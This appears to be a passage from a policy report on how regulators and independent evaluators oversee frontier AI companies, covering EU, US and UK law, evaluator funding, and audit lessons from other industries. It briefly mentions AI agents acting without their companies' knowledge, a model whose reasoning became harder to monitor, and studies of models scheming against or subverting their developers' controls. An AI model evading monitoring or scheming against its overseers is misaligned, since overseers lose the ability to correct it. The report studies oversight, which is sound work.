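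The office took its next formal step on Friday 6 November, when it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which ones had happened in Europe, and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had sent the office incident reports, as the Act requires, but it had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It was still analysing the replies to its August questions. Virkkunen said a formal investigation was a possible next step.

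She suggested that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents will miss some of the most worrying ones, even when companies are honest. The office could test this by asking companies how they search for incidents as well as how many they have found. A report of two incidents is much better evidence if the company searched all its logs than if it reported them because a victim complained twice.

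Before the powers took effect, Christoph had said the office could begin either by asking every signatory of the code how it was keeping its commitments or by waiting for something to go wrong. The office did some of both. Its safety questions in August look like routine supervision, while it asked the November questions in response to particular incidents. Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests that penalties will take longer. Under that law the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

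### Whose standard the office applies

A regulator needs both access to a company's framework and a standard to judge it by. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office can in principle find a framework inadequate even if the company follows it perfectly. But the code has companies propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that this hides value judgements inside technical documents. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one. Another company could count refusals as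 failures and report a much safer-looking result. In her second, less reassuring example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its good behaviour in training and tests. Better measurements could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Companies would have to say what they chose at each point and why, and officials could compare their answers. The list would make an adequacy review easier, because a company whose choices were consistently laxer than its rivals' would stand out. But it would not show the office when to act, because it would set no limit on the risk a company may accept, and all the companies could be too lax.

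Virkkunen has offered a simpler standard, telling reporters that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. The principle is sensible, but enforcing it would penalise companies that report a danger and spare those that understate it. Holden Karnofsky described the same pressure to understate danger inside Anthropic, when a high test result could force a costly slowdown. The office can reduce the problem by checking the results of companies that report no danger at least as carefully as the results of companies that report one.

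The AI Office has outside help with such checks. Its scientific panel has 60 experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant in 2025. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, summarising a Politico article, reported that the office has also hired independent researchers, including people from METR, to help with supervision. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it knows the companies well, but the office would need to keep that work separate from METR's work for the office. A company may redact material it shows METR by invitation, while the AI Office can demand the same material unredacted.

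Officials can also hear from people the company did not choose. The office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints. Under Article 89, a business that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the provider has broken the Act. These businesses may notice undocumented changes to a model before regulators do, but they are unlikely to know whether a safety committee did its job.

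### American states enforce companies' own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. The developer must also send that office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally. This last duty covers models that the company does not release, which European law may not cover.

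The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for the companies the law covers. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, and California would have to prove 600 violations at the full penalty to match it. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could still hurt it more than the fine, especially with business customers and investors.

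California's law mostly supports adherence reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework. The law requires a framework to cover subjects such as thresholds and safeguards, but does not specify how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. Officials can object if a company ignores its framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they cannot reject a framework just because it is weak. A company therefore has a legal reason to promise less. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also showed that a case can depend on the meaning of a passage the company wrote.

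New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 in most respects, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. SB 53 requires no audit, although California has since passed separate laws on AI auditors. Officials in California will seldom learn of a violation that leaves no public trace. This is the main weakness of the state's approach, and an annual audit would help with it.

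An audit can still miss problems, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about a similar proposal for federal law. The company writes both the framework and the report on each model, and decides which passages to redact. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed the framework would not notice if the report left out an inconvenient test, or if the company redacted something embarrassing as a trade secret. Khan recommends that companies also file a complete copy in confidence with a regulator, and that somebody have the power to decide disputes over redactions. The EU's code already provides for the complete copy.

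### Federal inquiries and promises

No federal law requires companies to have a safety framework. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. According to the Associated Press, the accord is a form of self-policing, and a company that ignored it would break no law. The accord could still matter indirectly, because if a company tells the public that an independent auditor has examined its controls, that statement has to be true.

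The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, can pursue false statements of this kind. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, which seems to be a stronger power than the AI Office has over models. But its standard is whether a company misled people, and a company that openly accepted a high risk of catastrophe might not have misled anyone.

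### Proposals for compulsory testing before release

In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on voluntary checks of new models. The same week, OpenAI published a proposal that went further in requiring CAISSI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before their release and companies to hire an independent auditor every year. The proposal also called for Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then prevent states from applying their own rules to the same risks.

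Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the proposal clause by clause. CAISSI could not block a release under the proposal, and if it missed a deadline, the company could go ahead. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the centre's earlier name).

Suppose, for example, that CAISSI has two teams, each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks, and the deadline is also six weeks. If four developers each submit a model in the same week, two of the models will reach the public without an evaluation, even though the teams could do about 17 evaluations a year (2 × 52 / 6). Developers often release models close together because they compete, and a company that wanted to avoid an evaluation could submit its model when it knew the teams were busy.

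If the default were instead that companies had to wait until the evaluation was finished, a shortage of testers would delay releases, and developers would have good reason to want a bigger budget for CAISSI. The centre would also face strong pressure to approve models quickly. Neither default makes up for missing staff, but a compulsory wait would at least make the shortage visible.

Khan also objects to the sequence. Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISSI would need years to develop tests for loss of control or for AI systems that improve themselves. In the meantime, companies might be subject to neither regime. Even defining terms takes time. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and four years later the government had not settled which incidents count. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state laws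 in force until CAISSI had shown it could do the work.

Khan also suggests reconsidering who does the testing. OpenAI's proposal relies partly on a private industry of assessors that hardly exists yet. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster to build and more independent. That seems right for a few difficult evaluations, but less so for annual audits of internal controls, which accounting firms already know how to do for other purposes.

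Anthropic published its own proposal eight days after OpenAI's. The proposal, modeled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the release of a system that failed its tests. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Two of the companies that Congress would regulate support some form of compulsory testing but disagree about whether a failed test should stop a release. For people outside the companies, the power to stop a release matters more than the testing requirement, because a regulator without that power has to rely on publicity or the company's conscience.

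### Britain's ten gaps

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for new legislation. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee reasoned that AISI has no statutory power, so no British body can insist on testing a model before release or prevent the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk. The committee wanted a single independent body with power over the whole supply chain, from developers to the businesses that use their models. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy, subjects that company frameworks mostly ignore.

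A Commons committee then examined catastrophic risks in an inquiry that opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). MPs put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and government officials. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that the companies apply different safety thresholds and that each judges for itself whether its models meet them.

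The resulting report, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Half of them are gaps in evidence:

- AISI and other public bodies have no legal right of access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims.
- Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
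- They do not have to report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Three more gaps concern control over what companies do. There are too few rules on training, internal use and containment, no power to halt a release, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The remaining two gaps are the lack of any official definition of unacceptable risk and weak liability law.

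The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". They would need a new assessment after any material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use. The proposed regulator could require independent verification, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control. Because its powers would begin during development, it could have examined an incident like the Hugging Face attack without first establishing whether the model was on the market.

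Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This would provide an official standard for judging frameworks, which Martino Lena's list of choices lacks. Ministers may find it politically unpleasant to name an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so they could instead begin by barring companies from releasing models with particular abilities unless specified safeguards are in place, which is closer to what AISI can measure.

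The report acknowledges that a British law would be difficult to enforce because most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does, but its market is smaller than the EU's, and a company might release a model there later or not at all. This condition would put the least pressure on a developer that publishes its model's weights, since people in Britain could download the model anyway.

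The government has not committed to these powers. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee that countries should agree on four "guardrails", one of which would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him as asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluations. Companies can decline that offer. Burnham wants an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Commons committee had warned that negotiations abroad should not delay safeguards at home.

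### Powers without experts, and experts without powers

The table below compares the legal position in each place.

| Place | What companies must provide | What officials can demand | What officials can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Unredacted framework, model reports and incident reports, under the code or an equivalent | Documents, answers and access to models | Adherence, evidence and, against a broad legal duty, adequacy |
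| California | Public framework and model reports; incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state | Documents, in an investigation | Adherence and misleading statements |
| New York, from 2027 | Public framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Documents, in an investigation | Mostly adherence |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Annual audits | Depends largely on what the auditors examine | Mostly adherence |
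| US federal government | No framework or report | Documents and testimony, in an FTC inquiry | Misleading statements |
| UK | No framework or report | Nothing specific to frontier models | Only what companies agree to let AISI test |

A common objection to giving regulators new powers is that officials will not know how to use them. This is partly true of the AI Office. Its safety unit has about 40 people, too few to examine every frontier model in depth even if every company gave full access. In November the office was still working through the August replies, and it had learned of some incidents from newspapers.

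But some of the most useful evidence takes very little expertise to obtain. Outsiders could only complain when the model reports that Reed and colleagues checked left out full details of elicitation. The AI Office can now request such details by letter. If it learns that a model failed 20 attempts, one statistician can quickly work out how little that proves. The dispute over whether OpenAI specified its safeguards for Astra before continuing development also depends largely on dated documents, which a competent lawyer at the AI Office could request if OpenAI offers Astra in Europe.

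The objection is much stronger for tests of the model itself. The right of access under Article 92 is of little use if the office cannot elicit a model's full abilities, and a poor test might be worse than none, because a company could cite it as official reassurance. The office can contract METR or members of its scientific panel to run these tests, as it has apparently begun to do, but such experts are scarce too.

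AISI has the opposite problem, expertise without legal power. Its experts have found flaws that companies then fixed, but it has depended on companies continuing to cooperate. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, but Martino Lena reports that the company did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, so it can hardly have been hostile to outside scrutiny in general. It may have had good reasons for not giving access, but AISI had no right to overrule them, and its staff could not test the model until after its release.

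A government can make up for a lack of experts more easily than for a lack of legal power. It can hire consultants, borrow staff from another institute or start with the questions that need the least technical skill. But more testers will not help if a company declines to show a model to AISI. A country with limited political time should therefore probably pass the access law first, provided the law does not let a release go ahead automatically when officials run out of time.

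Even the EU's powers might not have solved the Mythos 5.1 problem in time. Under Article 92, the AI Office is expected to request information and find it insufficient before it evaluates a model, unless the scientific panel raises an alert. The office spent more than two months on the replies to its first requests, and a company can release a new model in far less time.

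## Money, access and independence outside government

Groups outside government can often move faster than the AI Office. The Midas Project took less than a week to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework. But these groups have to raise their own money, compete with AI companies for staff and ask those same companies for access. These constraints affect how far anyone can rely on their findings.

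### Who pays the reviewers

Donations provide almost all of METR's funding. Its 2024 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows income of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million. The surplus would have covered about eight months of spending at that year's rate. METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and AISI. It also earns a little from a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI.

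METR accepts no money from AI companies, and it has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, if these came to less than half of its funding. That rule could have left METR dependent on people whose wealth depended on the companies it assessed. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies.

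METR still uses the companies' models for free, and Barnes lists this among METR's conflicting incentives. The $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation equals about 5% of METR's total spending in 2024. If METR paid for the models, it would no longer be accepting a favour, but donors' money would go to the companies under review.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, also charges developers because free work would subsidise private companies, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. That is a fair point, but a paying client can also hire a different evaluator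 next time.

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It named its investors but not how much they had invested. Apollo now also develops software for monitoring AI agents, and its priority customers are companies at the forefront of building or using them. This work overlaps awkwardly with its pilot at OpenAI, where it examines whether the company would notice a model subverting OpenAI's controls. A harsh finding could help Apollo sell its monitoring software, but Apollo could also soften its findings in the hope of selling the software to OpenAI. Apollo's published conflict rules don't mention product sales. It has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first, but the other two directors could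 outvote him.

The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies, Big Tech and governments. Its *Finances* mentions more than 1,800 donations since its early days, but its audited *Financial Statements* show that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025. They also show that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, on whose board the Institute's executive director sits. The money probably comes from a large gift the programmer Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. Part of that gift serves as an endowment, and the Institute did little fundraising in 2025. It says Buterin has no role in its decisions. An endowment is safer than relying on an annual donor, who could stop giving over an unwelcome grade.

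The Institute also does much more than rate companies. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from the $17.4 million that ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists for 2024. It gave $26.7 million of the 2025 total to other charities as grants, and spent more on media and outreach than on its own personnel. The accounts do not list the cost of the AI Safety Index separately.

SaferAI discloses less about its funders. When it sought support through Manifund, a platform where grantmakers explain their decisions in public, it could not publish a full list and said only that several institutions and private donors in AI safety supported it. BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI* describes SaferAI as advising leading AI companies on their frameworks while also rating companies, as it did with G42. Donors can have good reasons for wanting privacy, but readers of SaferAI's ratings should be able to check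 whether any company, or anyone with a large stake in one, also pays for them.

The two rights-minded groups have quite different funding. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in 2018 and is its main funder, according to the institute's *Our funders*. The foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2026) lists the institute as one of the trust's three centres. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) in Washington accepts company money. According to an unofficial copy of CDT's financial page, Google and Meta each gave $500,000 or more in 2024, Amazon and Microsoft each gave $100,000 or more, and OpenAI gave $50,000 or more. If the copy is accurate, these five developers gave at least $1.25 million, equal to about 14% of CDT's spending.

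| Body | Scale | Main funders | Dealings with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million spent in 2024; 27 technical staff named in 2026 | Foundations, individuals and pooled funds; some money from AISI and the AI Office | No payments; free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Seed investment, amount not disclosed in its announcement | Investors, paying clients and some philanthropy | Paid evaluations; monitoring software for sale |
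| SaferAI | Said it could use another €2 million or more | Full list not disclosed | Advises companies and rates them |
| Future of Life Institute | $46.2 million spent in 2025 | One related foundation | Refuses their money |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | One of three Nuffield centres | Nuffield Foundation, with additional funders | The industry body techUK was a partner in its founding |
| CDT | $9.2 million spent in 2024 | Foundations and technology companies | At least $1.25 million from five developers in 2024 |

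A group that refuses company money can end up depending on a few philanthropists instead. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from a single funder, Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, directed about 86% of its roughly $34 million in 2025 to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Philanthropists who worry most about catastrophe tend to fund groups that study it. Their money has created most of the existing independent testing, but several reviewers could shrink at once if a few of these funders changed their minds.

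### Few people can test a model well

The job advert *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* says that an evaluations engineer will develop an intuition for how models behave "that almost no one else has". That claim may be exaggerated to attract applicants, but the advert attributes the intuition to testing models from the major developers every couple of weeks. Someone without that access can study the statistics and biology of testing but gets far less practice at drawing out what a new model can do.

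Barnes has written that METR's main constraint is growing its team, and that rising pay at AI companies makes hiring harder. In 2024 the best-paid employee on METR's tax return received about $270,000, including pay from a related organisation. That is more than twice the top salary the AI Office advertised a year later, but far below what the leading companies can pay. When SaferAI applied to Manifund, its team collectively had all the skills it needed, but many members were junior, and most of the experienced ones came from neighbouring fields such as aviation standards and labour policy.

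Because there are so few experts, the same people review most of the industry, and a mistake in their methods can spread through several reports before anyone notices. A company can also weaken a reviewing organization by hiring two or three of its staff. But a small, experienced team can compare developers in a way that scattered newcomers could not. METR's joint study of four companies depended on people who already knew how such models behave. Relying on a small group for difficult tests seems worth these risks while the field is young, provided that someone outside the group occasionally repeats the work.

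Demand for outside testing may soon grow faster than the supply of testers. Fathom points out that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, and some state laws refer to independent verification organisations. If lawmakers require such reviews before enough people can do them, some companies will get reviewers who can do little more than fill in a checklist.

### Access on the developer's terms

Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Companies can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The terms used to be much more restrictive. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asked people not to call that work an audit. By October 2026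 METR could publish findings about Anthropic without the company's approval.

Confidentiality still limits what reviewers can say between reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it may see its output. Staff may use only public information when commenting on a developer, and should avoid blanket statements such as "no company has this capability." METR treats even confirming that it lacks access to something as a possible leak, because people could use a series of such answers to work out what it does have.

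Under these rules, a METR researcher who has seen an alarming result in an unreleased model cannot hint at it in an interview, and outsiders can learn nothing from METR's silence about a new release. But METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and none of them would keep working with it if their plans reached a competitor. The rules also stop staff from offering casual reassurance based on secret evidence, which would be just as hard to check as a casual warning. Every contract could reduce the harm from this secrecy by naming a public body, such as AISI, that the reviewer may inform at once about a serious danger.

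Apollo Research argues that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. If so, a group that refuses every compromise with developers cannot do the most informative tests. But a group that gains such access has a lot to lose by offending the developer, especially if only one or two developers grant it access. A reviewer with access to five companies would be harmed less by losing one.

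### Moving between companies, reviewers and governments

Some people begin their careers in this field at GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists 74 people in its three-month fellowship that year, and lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI among the places its alumni went. People who once shared an office may later work on the same model as a company employee, a legislative adviser and a government tester.

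Reviewers also change employers. Ryan Greenblatt worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor from Redwood Research and is now listed among METR's staff. Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer in 2024 and was at the AI Underwriting Company by January 2026. Adam Gleave sat on METR's board in 2024 and also recommended a grant to SaferAI through Manifund, where he declared no significant relationship with its team. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but the examples show how closely connected reviewers are.

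A tester who hopes for a job at OpenAI may hesitate to embarrass it, and a former employee may still own shares. Someone who has spent years inside a company may also see its habits as normal. But a person who has helped train a frontier model knows which logs exist, who signs off a release and what an evasive answer sounds like. The AI Office and AISI have hired people from developers for this knowledge.

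Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and outside reviewers, in either direction. A long unpaid cooling-off period would put off many candidates, and the field already has too few. Narrower rules would do less harm. For example, recruits from a company could sell their shares and stay out of reviews of that company for two years, and a reviewer who starts talking to a company about a job could leave any review of it that day. Apollo already excludes people with a financial interest from an evaluation, and it could state that job talks count as a financial interest.

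### Technical experts and rights experts

Groups with technical staff mostly study cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. SaferAI builds risk models for all three, while METR concentrates on losing control of AI agents and Apollo on models that scheme against the people using them. Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* lists the institute's objectives for 2025–28, which include how AI affects people, its use in the public sector and the redistribution of power. They also include incentives for managing AI risks, so the division between the institute and the technical groups isn't absolute.

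Companies' choices about access widen the gap. For the embedded reviews they announced in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let in model testers, a biosecurity group and a consultancy, but no rights organisation. This leaves some effects of the safeguards themselves poorly examined. Suppose a company scans 10 million conversations a day for signs that someone is planning a biological attack, and the scanner wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 10,000 conversations a day by mistake. A technical evaluator would measure how many dangerous requests the scanner catches, but an adequacy review should also cover what a privacy lawyer would ask: who reads the wrongly flagged conversations, how long the company keeps them and whether it passes any to the police.

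CDT's Laura Lazaro Cabrera warned that the summer's incidents should not absorb all the Commission's resources. If the Commission lets headlines guide its enforcement, it will tend to miss harms that build up slowly, such as thousands of slightly biased decisions, none of them newsworthy. She was asking regulators to examine more of what developers do, so CDT's income from developers is no reason to dismiss her warning. Still, the break-in at Hugging Face was real evidence of danger, and a safety unit of about 40 people was right to ask about it first. To keep such incidents from taking up all its resources, the Commission could reserve some posts for rights specialists, whatever is in the news.

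A deeper reason to involve people who aren't model testers is that testing involves value judgements. Those that Martino Lena finds in technical documents include what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She adds that extra experts don't settle these questions if they grade against standards that the companies wrote. For instance, a tester may establish that a safeguard fails once in 200 attempts, but whether that is acceptable depends on who would be hurt, what they would gain from the model and whether they had any say.

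Her argument leaves technical evidence just as important, because nobody can sensibly accept or reject a failure rate that no one has measured. But it means a panel of machine-learning researchers has no special authority over the final decision. Rights groups can contribute to that decision without seeing the model if they get the measurements in a form they can use. To challenge how the company made its own decision, they would also need to see its records.

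### Academics' access, computing and legal protection

University researchers who have only a customer's access to closed models can study models with public weights in more depth. They can retrain these models, remove their safeguards and examine their inner workings without asking permission. This is a good way to develop methods, but the results may not carry over to closed models, and researchers can't learn from them how a company runs its safety committee.

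Computing costs are another barrier. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing. The free model use in the Hugging Face investigation was worth two-thirds of that sum. A university group repeating the analysis at full price would need a substantial grant for that project alone. A developer can solve the problem by providing free credits, but it then chooses which academics get to study it.

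Developers might also sue researchers or close their accounts. Testing a safeguard usually means trying to make a model do what its terms of use forbid, so an honest researcher can look much like an attacker. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours, rules that protect people who test systems in good faith. Researchers would have to follow established good practice to be protected, and the protection would be limited to avoid leaving a gap in liability for harm.

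A safe harbour only for accredited auditors would not protect a doctoral student who finds a way past a biology filter. It would be fairer to base protection on how testers behave, including whether they limit the risk to others, protect any personal data and tell the developer before publishing. A developer can promise not to sue, but it can later withdraw the promise and cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. A statute would offer firmer protection, though it should also cover account closures, since losing access could end a research project just as a lawsuit could.

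### Grants, pooled funds, secondments and shared computing

Public grants would reduce reviewers' dependence on both companies and a few philanthropists. METR's funding from AISI and its contract with the AI Office show that this can work on a small scale. But a government can cut a grant after an awkward report, and METR may find it harder to criticise AISI while taking its money. Multi-year grants from more than one country would lessen both problems.

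Pooled funds put some distance between the giver and the reviewer. METR receives money through pools run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden. Developers could pay into a similar fund if an independent board chose the reviewers. A charge of 0.05% of revenue on a developer that takes in $20 billion a year would raise $10 million annually, more than METR spent in 2024. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives to direct payment should be explored urgently, and experiments with auditors in other industries offer some evidence on how well such alternatives work. The fund's board would need members from outside AI safety, or the fund would probably support the same kinds of work as existing philanthropy.

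Secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation, could help with the split in expertise. A CDT lawyer could spend six months at METR while a METR engineer helped CDT read system cards. Because both have jobs to return to, they have less reason to please their host than someone hoping to be hired. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has made a related proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier companies. Officials would gain access and experience. But placing two people at each of five companies would take up a quarter of the AI Office's safety unit, so the office would have to hire first.

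Shared computing would help academics most. A public institute could buy computing and model access in bulk and let researchers apply for it. At the stated value of OpenAI's credits, $10 million would pay for about 25 investigations on the scale of the Hugging Face one. Developers would also have to provide unreleased models and models without safeguards, because researchers could not get these with money alone. It would also matter that the institute picked the projects, because a developer that picked them could keep its most persistent critics out of a publicly funded facility.

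## What other industries show about reviewers' skill and independence

AI developers only recently began opening their records to outsiders, so there is little direct evidence on whether auditors review a company more honestly when it did not choose them. Older industries provide more evidence. Pollution auditors in India, bank supervisors in Germany and aviation officials in the United States all had to judge companies' claims about their own risks. In each case, researchers or investigators later compared those claims with what had happened.

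### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure water and air pollution, and report to the state regulator. The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could lose the certificate for filing inaccurate reports. They also could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The rules did not produce honest audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

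To find out whether better incentives would help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
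- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

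Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings put only 41% within it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by 23.4 percentage points:

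23.4 / 28.8 = 81%

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where there are few reviewers and a regulator could more easily change the terms they work under than replace them.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

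The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest audits changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the consequences, so an honest audit of an AI company may change little if the regulator can't or won't act on it.

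### Repeat checks on AI tests

A regulator could use the same kind of repeat check in an evidence review. A second team would rerun a random sample of the tests in a model report, using the same version of the model. The first team would not know in advance which tests the second team would pick.

But 20% would probably be too low a rate for AI. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8^10). An AI evaluator might produce only three reports a year. At the same rate, an evaluator who falsified all three would have only a 49% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8^3). To reach 89%, the regulator would have to check about half of all reports. This would be expensive, though the second team could save time by repeating only the tests that the company's main safety claim depends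 on.

A bonus for matching the repeat check would work less well for AI evaluations than in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same chimney with the same standard method and get a result close to the truth. Two AI evaluators who use the same weak prompting method will get the same wrong answer. A regulator that paid them for agreeing would discourage them from using better methods. It could instead pay a bonus for each serious fault that a second team confirms, although some evaluators might then exaggerate minor faults.

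Repeat checks also can't replace an adequacy review. In Gujarat the law had already set the limits, so nobody asked the auditors to judge how much pollution was acceptable.

### German banks and their own risk models

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under the older rules, a bank needed the same share of capital for nearly every unsecured loan to a company. In 2007 the international agreement Basel II allowed banks to use their own statistical models instead. The models estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and the bank needed less capital for loans that looked safe. A supervisor had to approve each model first. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and compare its estimates with real defaults every year.

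This system resembles a safety framework that a regulator has approved. The company measures its own risk, and a low result saves it money. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) investigated whether German banks' results were accurate.

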